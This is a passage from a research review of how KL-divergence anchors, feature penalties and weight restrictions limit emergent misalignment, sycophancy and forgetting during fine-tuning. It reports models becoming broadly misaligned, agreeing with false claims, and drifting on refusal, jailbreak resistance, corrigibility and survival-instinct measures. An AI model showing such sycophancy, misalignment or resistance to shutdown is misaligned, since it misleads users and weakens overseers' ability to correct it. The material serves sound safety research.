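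They measured efficiency by how low the training loss could go for a given size of change. To do this, they scaled each fine-tune's weights up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow one, usually with smaller weights, even though the narrow solution only had to give bad advice about medicine.

To measure stability, they disturbed the weights with random noise:

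x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where x is the original set of weights, y is a random direction at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y has the same length as x, so does the result, which means the disturbance changes the direction of the fine-tune without making it larger. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one.

One proposed explanation is that the narrow solution has to recognise a medical question before it misbehaves, and occasional mistakes in that recognition are costly. Suppose that a narrow model recognises 99% of the questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 98% on those, but only 0.1% on the questions it misses. Its average loss is

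0.99 × (−ln 0.98) + 0.01 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.089.

A broad model that always assigns 95% probability to the bad answer has a loss of only 0.051. It is less confident on most questions but avoids the rare large penalties. Nobody has confirmed that this is what happens inside the models.

The broad solution also had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, on medical questions as well as general ones. This may help explain why Kaczér and colleagues could contain misalignment with a penalty on the training data alone. If the broad solution requires more divergence even on medical prompts, a penalty on those prompts will favour the narrow solution, and so have some effect on general questions it doesn't cover. But the penalty also discourages the narrow solution, which is consistent with the loss of trained behaviour at higher β.

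### When the penalty is lifted

After producing a narrow model, Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and kept training on the bad medical advice. The steering vectors and adapters moved back to the broad solution, and the models became generally misaligned. Conversely, adding the penalty to a model that was already broadly misaligned eventually made it narrow.

The anchor had therefore kept the model away from the solution that training tends towards, but it hadn't made the narrow solution stable. Kaczér and colleagues likewise describe the defence as fragile, since a little training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. Ending training doesn't undo the protection, because the weights then stop changing. The danger is later training on similar examples without the anchor, for instance when a customer fine-tunes the corrected model. We can't tell from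 the experiment whether training on an unrelated task would have the same effect.

Corrections may involve a similar choice between a broad change and a narrow one. From the vitamin prompt, the model could learn the narrow lesson of disagreeing with users who are wrong, or the broad lesson of disagreeing with users in general. If every correction example contains a false claim, both lessons fit the data, and the broad one doesn't require the model to check who is right. Anchor prompts in which the user is right would directly counteract the broad lesson. If the developer later dropped them and continued training on false claims, the model could drift towards contradicting everybody. This is a prediction from the experiments on bad medical advice, and nobody in these studies tested it on a sycophancy correction.

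### Anchoring with 300 examples

To write parallel examples in other fields, a developer must first guess where the drift might appear. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested what happens when the anchor set is small and covers the relevant situations poorly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each defence about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared seven methods, including mixing the examples into the training data, penalizing changes in internal activity, and removing the part of each update that would affect the examples.

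The KL penalty on the 300 examples gave a better trade-off than simple mixing or the more sophisticated methods between teaching the model to give bad medical advice and preserving its general alignment. Longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further, but no method eliminated it. Mixing prevented misalignment only when the researchers weighted the alignment examples so heavily that the model learned the medical task less well.

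A KL penalty might work better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning keeps rewarding the model for making the supplied answers more likely, so the model can memorise 300 answers while its behaviour elsewhere changes. Azarbal and colleagues observed such overfitting with mixed data. A KL penalty is lowest when the model's predictions match the original's at every token, including the probabilities of words that don't appear in the supplied answer. Each example therefore carries more information about the original model, and the penalty doesn't reward the model for becoming more confident in the answer than the original was.

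The result appears to conflict with that of Kaczér and colleagues, who sharply reduced general misalignment with only about 270 interleaved examples. Their examples came from a broad collection of chat data, and the choice of examples matters. Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing worked better with a more diverse safety dataset. The two groups also used different thresholds for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. Mixing could have prevented most of the extreme answers and still left many mildly bad ones, which only the stricter threshold would count.

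### Protection close to the anchor prompts

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues used harmless training data. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a small model, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model agreed with the user in every example of the second kind.

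The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm false claims. Ignorance doesn't explain the agreement, because the results include only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly. Sycophancy rose on other mathematical questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medicine. This training is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning than training on bad medical advice is, and it shows that teaching a useful skill with correct answers can cause broad drift.

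Azarbal and colleagues then tested whether examples of the model rejecting false claims about capital cities could prevent the drift. Protection depended on how close the examples were to the test prompts. Only examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on common divisors. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain, but the subject of the examples also mattered in a simpler setting.

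There, the model learned to assign colours to points based on a trigger word from one of seven categories. Retraining it to swap two colours for words about positive emotions destroyed its accuracy on all the other categories. Adding one word from another category to the training data preserved the right colours for that word but had little effect elsewhere. Adding five words from that category also gave some protection to categories that the added data didn't include. The experiment mixed in extra data instead of using a KL penalty, but it suggests that variety within an anchor set affects how far the protection extends.

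Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to estimate which prompts most need protection. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the harmful training prompts and on 822 other prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give the most harmful answers to those other prompts whose activity had been closest to the training prompts' average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance from that average and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no such pattern.

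The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern. Format also mattered, since misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

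A developer could compute these distances before a correction and choose anchor prompts that lie just outside the behaviour to be changed, in the same format as the correction data. For the vitamin prompt, the developer would prefer medical questions from users who are correct over recipes or poems. The same prompts would make a good test set, because the cues that triggered conditional misalignment in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues also resembled the training data. But Li and colleagues measured drift without an anchor, so it remains to be tested whether anchoring on the nearest prompts protects more behaviour than anchoring on a random sample.

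### What the anchor prompts leave unexplained

The choice of anchor prompts explains why Turner, Soligo and colleagues could keep the bad medical advice while Kaczér and colleagues lost much of it. It doesn't fully explain containment, because anchoring on the training data alone still removed over 90% of general misalignment, and 300 general examples gave useful protection without covering the test questions.

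The penalty may work partly by slowing learning. If misalignment appears only after the model has nearly learned the task, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, then anything that delays learning will reduce it. In their medical experiments, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. A fair test would compare an anchored model with an unanchored one stopped when it gave the same amount of bad advice. With insecure code and a β of 0.03, general misalignment fell steeply while the trained behaviour stayed at its full level, but early stopping might have done the same.

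The studies also used different models, training data, judges and coefficients. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would have to hold all of these constant and change only the anchor prompts. The experiments on common divisors come closest, but they used only one small model and their results varied widely.

### Penalizing 20 internal features instead

A KL penalty treats all changes in the output alike. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize only the internal changes they had linked to misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

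They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and looked for features whose activity had changed. Then they tested whether each feature had a causal role. Strengthening it in the original model should produce misalignment, and reversing the change in the misaligned model should reduce it. They chose 20 features and trained the original model again with an added penalty, which for a feature that promotes misalignment is

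max(0, z − z_ref)²,

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z_ref its activity in the frozen original. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than before. For features that decline with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Setting this penalty's weight to 1,000 reduced general misalignment after training on financial advice from 40% to 21%. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked in other fields. On average across six of those fields, an intermediate weight reduced misalignment by 93%, increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and reduced the trained behaviour by about 4% of its original rate.

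Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this with a KL penalty, using coefficients from 0.01 to 1. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty generally preserved less of the trained behaviour. Their baseline follows Kaczér and colleagues, who applied the penalty on the training data. The comparison is therefore little evidence about a KL penalty applied on other subjects, which also preserved the trained behaviour.

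The choice of features was essential, since penalizing 20 random features had no effect on misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues had tried a less selective penalty on changes in internal activity at every fifth layer, but it did almost nothing at any strength they tested. To find the right features, the developer needs a misaligned model to study and so has to know what kind of drift to expect. Features from one field also may not always help in another. Li and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on medical and financial advice, but nearly unrelated after training on insecure code. Removing the direction found with insecure code made the model trained on medical advice *more* misaligned.

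Misalignment also gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data with the penalty still in place, even when they froze all the layers after the penalized one. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could produce misaligned behaviour. Penalizing these together with the original 20 kept the misalignment rate lower, so training had apparently reached the broad solution through features the first penalty didn't cover. In the experiments by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, the broad solution returned after they removed the KL penalty.

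## Does divergence from the reference predict what the model forgets?

Forgetting, the loss of performance on tasks the model could do before, is a common side effect of narrow training, unlike emergent misalignment. A developer can't test every old ability, but can always measure the KL divergence from the reference on the new training prompts. If this divergence predicted forgetting, it would be an easily measured warning sign. Even then, a KL penalty might not prevent forgetting, and the evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence that divergence predicts forgetting.

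### Less forgetting without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four new tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot-control model's forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

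Milder training settings make a model learn less and forget less under either method, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement-learning run wouldn't show which method forgets less for the same amount of learning. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new task improved. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by forgetting, most of all in mathematics, where even small gains came with a lot of forgetting. SFT on chemistry gave much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models didn't avoid the problem.

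All the reinforcement-learning runs on these four tasks used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so something other than a KL penalty preserved the models' old abilities.

### An experiment with many right answers

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more runs than they could feasibly do with language models, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task together with an unrelated one, recognising items of clothing, from 500 images of each. It then trained on digits alone, and the researchers used its accuracy on clothing to measure how much it forgot.

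Because several labels are correct, a network can solve the task perfectly at different distances from the reference. Suppose the reference gives each of the five even labels a 20% probability for an even digit. A network that always answers 0 is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, away in reverse KL. One that answers 0 or 4 equally often is 0.92 nats away, and one that keeps all five labels equally likely has a divergence of zero. Shenfeld and colleagues labeled their SFT data with the 0-only and 0-or-4 schemes, using matching schemes for odd digits. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded any label with the correct parity.

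They produced about 500 networks per method, counting copies saved partway through training. For each of several measures of change, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. The table gives each curve's R², the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

| Measure of change from the reference | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
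| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than changes in the weights or in internal activity did. Some correlation is expected for all three, because any measure of distance tends to grow during training, and so does forgetting, but that doesn't explain why KL predicted it better. Networks trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning also fell on the same KL curve, even though they traded off learning and forgetting differently.

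The researchers then changed the distance deliberately. For each image, they took the reference's predictions, deleted the wrong labels and rescaled the rest, which gives the same kind of distribution as the closest perfect correction in the vitamin example. They drew training labels from this "oracle" distribution and used ordinary SFT. These networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. With labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning, SFT matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

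The oracle test is the best evidence that staying close to the reference reduces forgetting, because the researchers chose the target and forgetting changed with it. But training on labels close to the reference is different from training on distant labels with a penalty. Only the digit experiment included runs with an explicit penalty, at β = 0.1.

In the language models, forward KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They have no explanation for why a large change on the new task should harm performance on old ones.

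### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could affect forgetting. It trains on the model's own responses, and it makes wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which used both right and wrong responses from outside sources, behaved like SFT. GRPO and the first method also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a smaller KL divergence.

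The paper includes a proof that, with rewards of 0 or 1, on-policy training converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point. The proof treats training as repeatedly deleting the wrong responses and then fitting the model as closely as possible to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps don't complete that fit, and Sinha and colleagues showed that they can favour responses that were already common. Suppose a model answers the vitamin prompt with a curt correction 40% of the time, a warm one 20% of the time, and otherwise gives in. If exact gradient steps adjust a separate score for each kind of response, the warm share of corrections falls from a third to 11% by the time the model is 99% correct. That model is 0.59 nats from the reference, while the closest model with the same success rate is 0.46 nats away. On-policy training keeps this model fairly close, but an explicit penalty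 could still bring it closer.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the advantage of on-policy training on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. The SFT model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 41.6% to zero.

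Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the model's own responses have to be to limit forgetting. In one version of SFT, the original model generated all the training responses at the start, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. This version caused severe forgetting. In another, the current model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, and there was little or no forgetting. A developer may therefore be able to avoid most of the forgetting without generating new responses at every update.

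Surprisingly, SFT on the original model's correct responses failed, even though these responses follow the same kind of distribution as the oracle labels, which produced the least forgetting in the digit experiment. The difference is that Chen and colleagues' models didn't stay near the distribution that generated their data. After this SFT on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 39 from the reference, compared with 4 after GRPO. There were at most five responses per prompt, and repeated training on so few examples may have made the model much too confident in them. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues didn't test the effect of the number of responses. They found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task.

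Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, propose another reason. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward in GRPO produces no update, so a prompt far beyond the model's ability does little damage. SFT still pushes the model towards the supplied answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, on seven tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 2.3 points with GRPO and 10.4 with SFT. Their SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the GRPO runs, so the gap may not be due to the training method alone.

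Another result from Lai and colleagues fits their explanation poorly. When they removed the prompts on which the model had never succeeded, about half the data, average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. If those prompts had no effect, removing them should have made no difference. The KL penalty may explain the increase, because it applies to a prompt even when the reward gives no update. The difficult prompts could then have served as anchor prompts, but Lai and colleagues didn't test this.

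### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL on the new task for their two smallest models. Each cell in the table gives the divergence, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points. "Own-response SFT" trains on correct answers from the original model, and "SFT" trains on those from a much larger Llama model.

| Model and new task | Own-response SFT | SFT | GRPO |
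|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

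The correlation between divergence and forgetting across all 18 results is 0.52. Squaring it gives 0.27, compared with the R² of 0.71 in *RL's Razor*. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between GRPO and the other methods, because GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation falls to 0.37. In four of the six rows, the SFT method with the larger divergence caused less forgetting.

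The table also shows that a safe divergence on one task may be unsafe on another. After GRPO on Countdown, the Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 but lost no points on average, while Qwen lost 14 points after own-response SFT on general knowledge, at a divergence of only 3.0. Pooling such different tasks weakens the correlation, and a developer can't reuse a KL limit from one correction on the next without checking it.

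Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found an even less consistent relationship. They trained models to absorb new documents, either invented news stories that change known facts or biomedical texts from the BioASQ collection. For two models, they correlated KL on the training documents with forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive after training on the news stories, ranging from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative after training on BioASQ, and the lowest was −0.55.

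Each correlation uses only six trained models, so it would have to be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none was. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to 0.47. This range is hard to reconcile with the close relationship in *RL's Razor*, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, but it doesn't rule out a weaker positive correlation.

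The BioASQ runs also covered a narrower range of outcomes. Across five ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instruction-following scores varied by 12 points after training on the news stories but by only 7 after training on BioASQ. When models forget similar amounts, noise can easily hide or reverse a real trend. Shenfeld and colleagues included networks at every stage from slight change to heavy forgetting, which makes a trend much easier to see.

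### Removing the penalty from reinforcement learning

If a KL penalty were the reason that reinforcement learning forgets little, removing it should cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.05 and to zero. The two settings produced similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting for every model and task, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

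Lai and colleagues also found that the penalty had little effect on the tasks they trained on, but it seemed to matter on other tasks. The table compares GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) to GRPO without one. The last four rows are general benchmarks that weren't part of the training.

| Test | Original model | GRPO with KL | GRPO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the seven trained tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
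| MMMU, with written reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with written reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE, with written reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in a picture. Without the penalty, the score fell by 12.4 points when the model reasoned before answering but rose when it answered directly. Fine-tuning without the penalty therefore harmed the model's reasoning about pictures more than its ability to recognise objects.

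Training without the penalty was also unstable on the last three tasks. Lai and colleagues had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times before it converged. The table shows results from after those restarts, so a developer who trained only once might have got a much worse model. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training. That is a fair reading of the results on the trained tasks, but the fall on POPE suggests that the penalty also protected performance outside those tasks.

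### Adding the penalty to SFT

A KL penalty should have a larger effect in SFT, which moves models much further from the reference. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one with β = 0.1 while training on the news documents. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after fine-tuning without the penalty, and after fine-tuning with it.

| Model | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics |
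|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 / 40.9 / 40.1 | 80.7 / 65.8 / 69.8 | 49.9 / 24.5 / 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 / 35.1 / 33.7 | 85.3 / 68.1 / 64.9 | 20.9 / 14.7 / 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.4 / 44.6 / 37.4 | 72.7 / 64.4 / 70.0 | 37.2 / 23.9 / 36.2 |

The penalty prevented most of the forgetting in the 3B model but lowered its score on the new facts by 7 points. It made little difference to the 7B model's mathematics and left Llama worse at following instructions. When the 3B model trained on BioASQ instead, instruction following fell further with the penalty than without it.

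Lowering the learning rate worked better for the 7B model than adding the penalty. With the lower rate, the model scored 36.3 on the new facts, 76.7 on instruction following and 45.2 on mathematics. Compared with the penalty, that was about 4 points lower on the new facts but almost 18 points higher on mathematics. An anchor to a reference model needs to outperform a lower learning rate, which is simpler and requires no second model.

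Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success when they made KL divergence the whole training objective. A frozen copy of the model predicts the next sentence of a document with the first part in its context. The model in training must match those predictions without the first part, so it has to learn what that part says. The 7B model trained this way scored 44.2 on the new facts, 77.7 on instruction following and 44.3 on mathematics. The frozen copy's predictions already reflect the new information, so matching them doesn't oppose the intended change the way an ordinary KL penalty does.

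Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, report worse results for the penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on finance and science questions with supplied answers that included written reasoning. They added the reverse KL from the original model, computed on the tokens of those answers, to the usual loss. The table shows accuracy on the new task and the average on five older benchmarks, which was 78.0 before training.

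| β | Finance: new / old | Science: new / old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 / 23.6 | not tested |
| 0.001 | 73.4 / 23.2 | 81.7 / 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 / 21.3 | 79.7 / 60.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 / 10.6 | 75.9 / 64.3 |

In finance, the strongest penalty reduced learning and more than halved what remained of the older abilities. The model's score on a coding test fell to zero. In science, the strongest penalty gave slightly better retention, but the model scored almost 6 points lower on the new task than it did with the weakest. Every science run used a penalty, so it's unclear whether any of the penalty strengths tested helped.

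The penalty may have failed partly because it covered only the supplied answers. At each token, it compared the two models' predictions after text that someone else had written, but on the older benchmarks the model continues its own text. On-policy training instead applies the penalty to text that the current model writes. Poor coverage might explain why the penalty didn't help in finance, but it doesn't obviously explain why the largest β did additional harm.

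Chavan and colleagues didn't report how far these penalized models ended up from the original. The penalty may have failed to keep them close, or they may have stayed close on the finance answers and forgotten anyway. Only the second possibility would be evidence against divergence as a predictor of forgetting.

### Restricting where the weights can move

Chavan and colleagues propose limiting changes to the weights instead. Their method, Subspace Tuning (SST), uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. SST protects the strongest 99% of these pairs. If ΔW is the change that the training algorithm proposes, the method applies

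(I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions. Multiplying on the left removes any change that would affect a protected output, and multiplying on the right removes any that would respond to a protected input. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 free directions on each side. The update then has 41² = 1,681 degrees of freedom instead of 16.8 million.

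The table averages the results for Qwen3-8B over science, finance, pathology and medicine.

| Training | New task | Old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| SFT with SST | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SFT with SST, directions recalculated every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Recalculating the protected directions lets the model learn more but weakens the protection, because directions that were protected at the start can become available later. Resetting the reference has a similar effect with a KL anchor.

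The restriction has to apply to the final update. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can restore changes that the restriction removed. In a test with a small Qwen model and eight short facts, Chavan and colleagues restricted the gradient before passing it to Adam, and 69% of the resulting change still fell in protected directions. When they restricted Adam's final step instead, none of the change did. The loss on unrelated sentences then rose by 0.13 nats per token, compared with 13.0 after unrestricted training.

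Models trained with SST also stayed closer to the original on general text, with a forward KL on Wikipedia articles two to four times smaller than that of the unrestricted models. Low divergence and low forgetting again occurred together, even though SST has no KL penalty. Weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment, but that doesn't conflict with this result, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the size of the changes and SST controls their direction.

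The comparison probably understates how well ordinary SFT can do. Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for SFT and SST without tuning it for either. In a separate test on finance, SFT reached its highest accuracy on the new task at a learning rate one-fifth as high.

### Is it the old data or the penalty?

Lai and colleagues tested replay of earlier data without a KL penalty. They trained a 3B model on three tasks in turn. With SFT, scores fell an average of 4.4 points from each task's best. When replay made up 25% of the SFT data, the drop was 2.8 points. With GRPO, which trains on-policy, it was only 0.4 points, without any old data.

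A KL penalty on earlier prompts combines both ideas, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. The experiment that trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat has this problem because its forward-KL penalty was a form of replay. With reverse KL on the same stored prompts, the largest model did worse than with no penalty, so old prompts are evidently not enough if the penalty is badly tuned.

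Azarbal and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the KL penalty from that of replaying old data, since their penalty worked better than mixing the same 300 examples into the training data. But they tested alignment, which can change separately from the capabilities that forgetting benchmarks measure. None of these studies trained the same model under all four conditions needed to separate the effects properly: no protection, replay alone, KL on the new data, and KL on the old data.

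KL training after SFT can also restore some of the performance a model lost on old tasks. Chavan and colleagues tested ReInvoke, an existing method that does this. It raised the average on old benchmarks from 34.7 to 73.7 after training on pathology and from 36.3 to 75.3 after medicine. After science, it recovered less and lowered the new-task score by 9 points, and after finance it recovered nothing.

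### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The choice between forward and reverse KL explains little of the disagreement about how well divergence predicts forgetting. Both predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment, and Chen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship than Shenfeld and colleagues did, even though both groups used forward KL. The choice may matter more when KL is used as a penalty, but Chavan and colleagues tried only reverse KL.

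On-policy sampling has the best experimental support. Shenfeld and colleagues varied it separately from the use of wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues varied how recently the model had generated its responses. Having the original model rewrite the material once isn't enough. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on such rewrites of the news documents, the models forgot about as much as before, and the rewrites often made instruction following worse.

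The choice of prompts for measuring divergence remains largely untested. Shenfeld, Chen and Padmanabhan measured divergence on the new task, and Chavan and colleagues measured it on general text, but none of them compared the two on the same models to see which better predicts forgetting. General text has an advantage in principle, because it can reveal changes that the new task's prompts never bring out. The comparison would be easy, since both measurements need only the finished model and its reference.

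The effects of sample size and a narrow range of outcomes are also untested. Researchers could test them with existing data by repeatedly drawing six networks with similar amounts of forgetting from the digit experiment and counting how often the correlation is negative.

### Which abilities suffer most

Even a reliable predictor of total forgetting wouldn't show which abilities a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model with its pretrained version, from before its developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. Fine-tuning usually did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most during that training. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

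The change sometimes improved a score. The final version of Qwen3-8B was worse than the pretrained version at BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems. Fine-tuning the final version on the news documents raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the pretrained model's 56.5. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. After a correction, a developer with access to the pretrained version could first test the abilities that differ most between the pretrained and final versions.

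## Which alignment traits still drift under an anchor?

Elcock and colleagues measured 15 traits that tests of knowledge and skill don't cover, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, admits ignorance or accepts being switched off. They measured these traits before and after training models on mathematics (the MATH dataset) or programming problems (TACO). Neither subject has much to do with the traits, so nearly every change they found is collateral drift.

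The traits fall into six domains:

- safety: refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals
- factuality: truthfulness and hallucination
- stance stability: consistent opinions and sycophancy
- social harm: toxicity and stereotyping
- controllability: corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems
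- instruction following

Elcock and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama chat models, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with plain SFT, with SFT plus a KL penalty, and with RLVR. They computed the penalty as reverse KL over the whole vocabulary on the mathematics or coding training examples. Any protection of refusals or honesty therefore had to carry over from prompts about other subjects.

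### Testing for "no change"

Elcock and colleagues used equivalence testing to check whether a trait had changed by less than 5 percentage points. The method starts from the assumption that the trait changed by at least that much, and the trait counts as equivalent only if the data rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely within 5 points of zero. An ordinary significance test can't establish that a trait stayed the same, because it only checks whether the data rule out zero change, and a small, noisy test will usually fail to do so even if the trait has moved a long way.

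Suppose a model's refusal rate falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 1. The interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, so the trait is equivalent. If the standard error is 4 instead, the interval runs from −7.6 to +5.6, and the result is indeterminate. A fall of 12 points with a standard error of 2 gives an interval from −15.3 to −8.7, so the trait has clearly shifted.

Four models and 15 traits give 60 results for each training method, averaged over mathematics and coding.

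| | Plain SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

SFT changed safety, factuality and controllability the most. RLVR produced three shifts, all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated much more because it attempted more questions. These results extend Cho and colleagues' finding beyond harmful requests. They don't show that the KL penalty was responsible for the difference between SFT and RLVR, because every RLVR run used the same small β of 0.005 and a learning rate a quarter to a half of SFT's.

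The tests for the six controllability traits, and for sycophancy, compare the probabilities a model gives to options A and B, so they measure stated preferences. A model could drift towards 50% just by getting worse at telling the options apart, without acquiring a new preference. For corrigibility, the paper's table of benchmarks also marks a *lower* rate of accepting modification as better, although its text treats acceptance as desirable. The results therefore show how much corrigibility changed, but not whether the change was good or bad.

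### What a stronger penalty preserved

Elcock and colleagues varied β on the two 3B models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. They counted 28 scores for each of the four combinations of model and subject, 112 in all.

| β | Mean absolute drift | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
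| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

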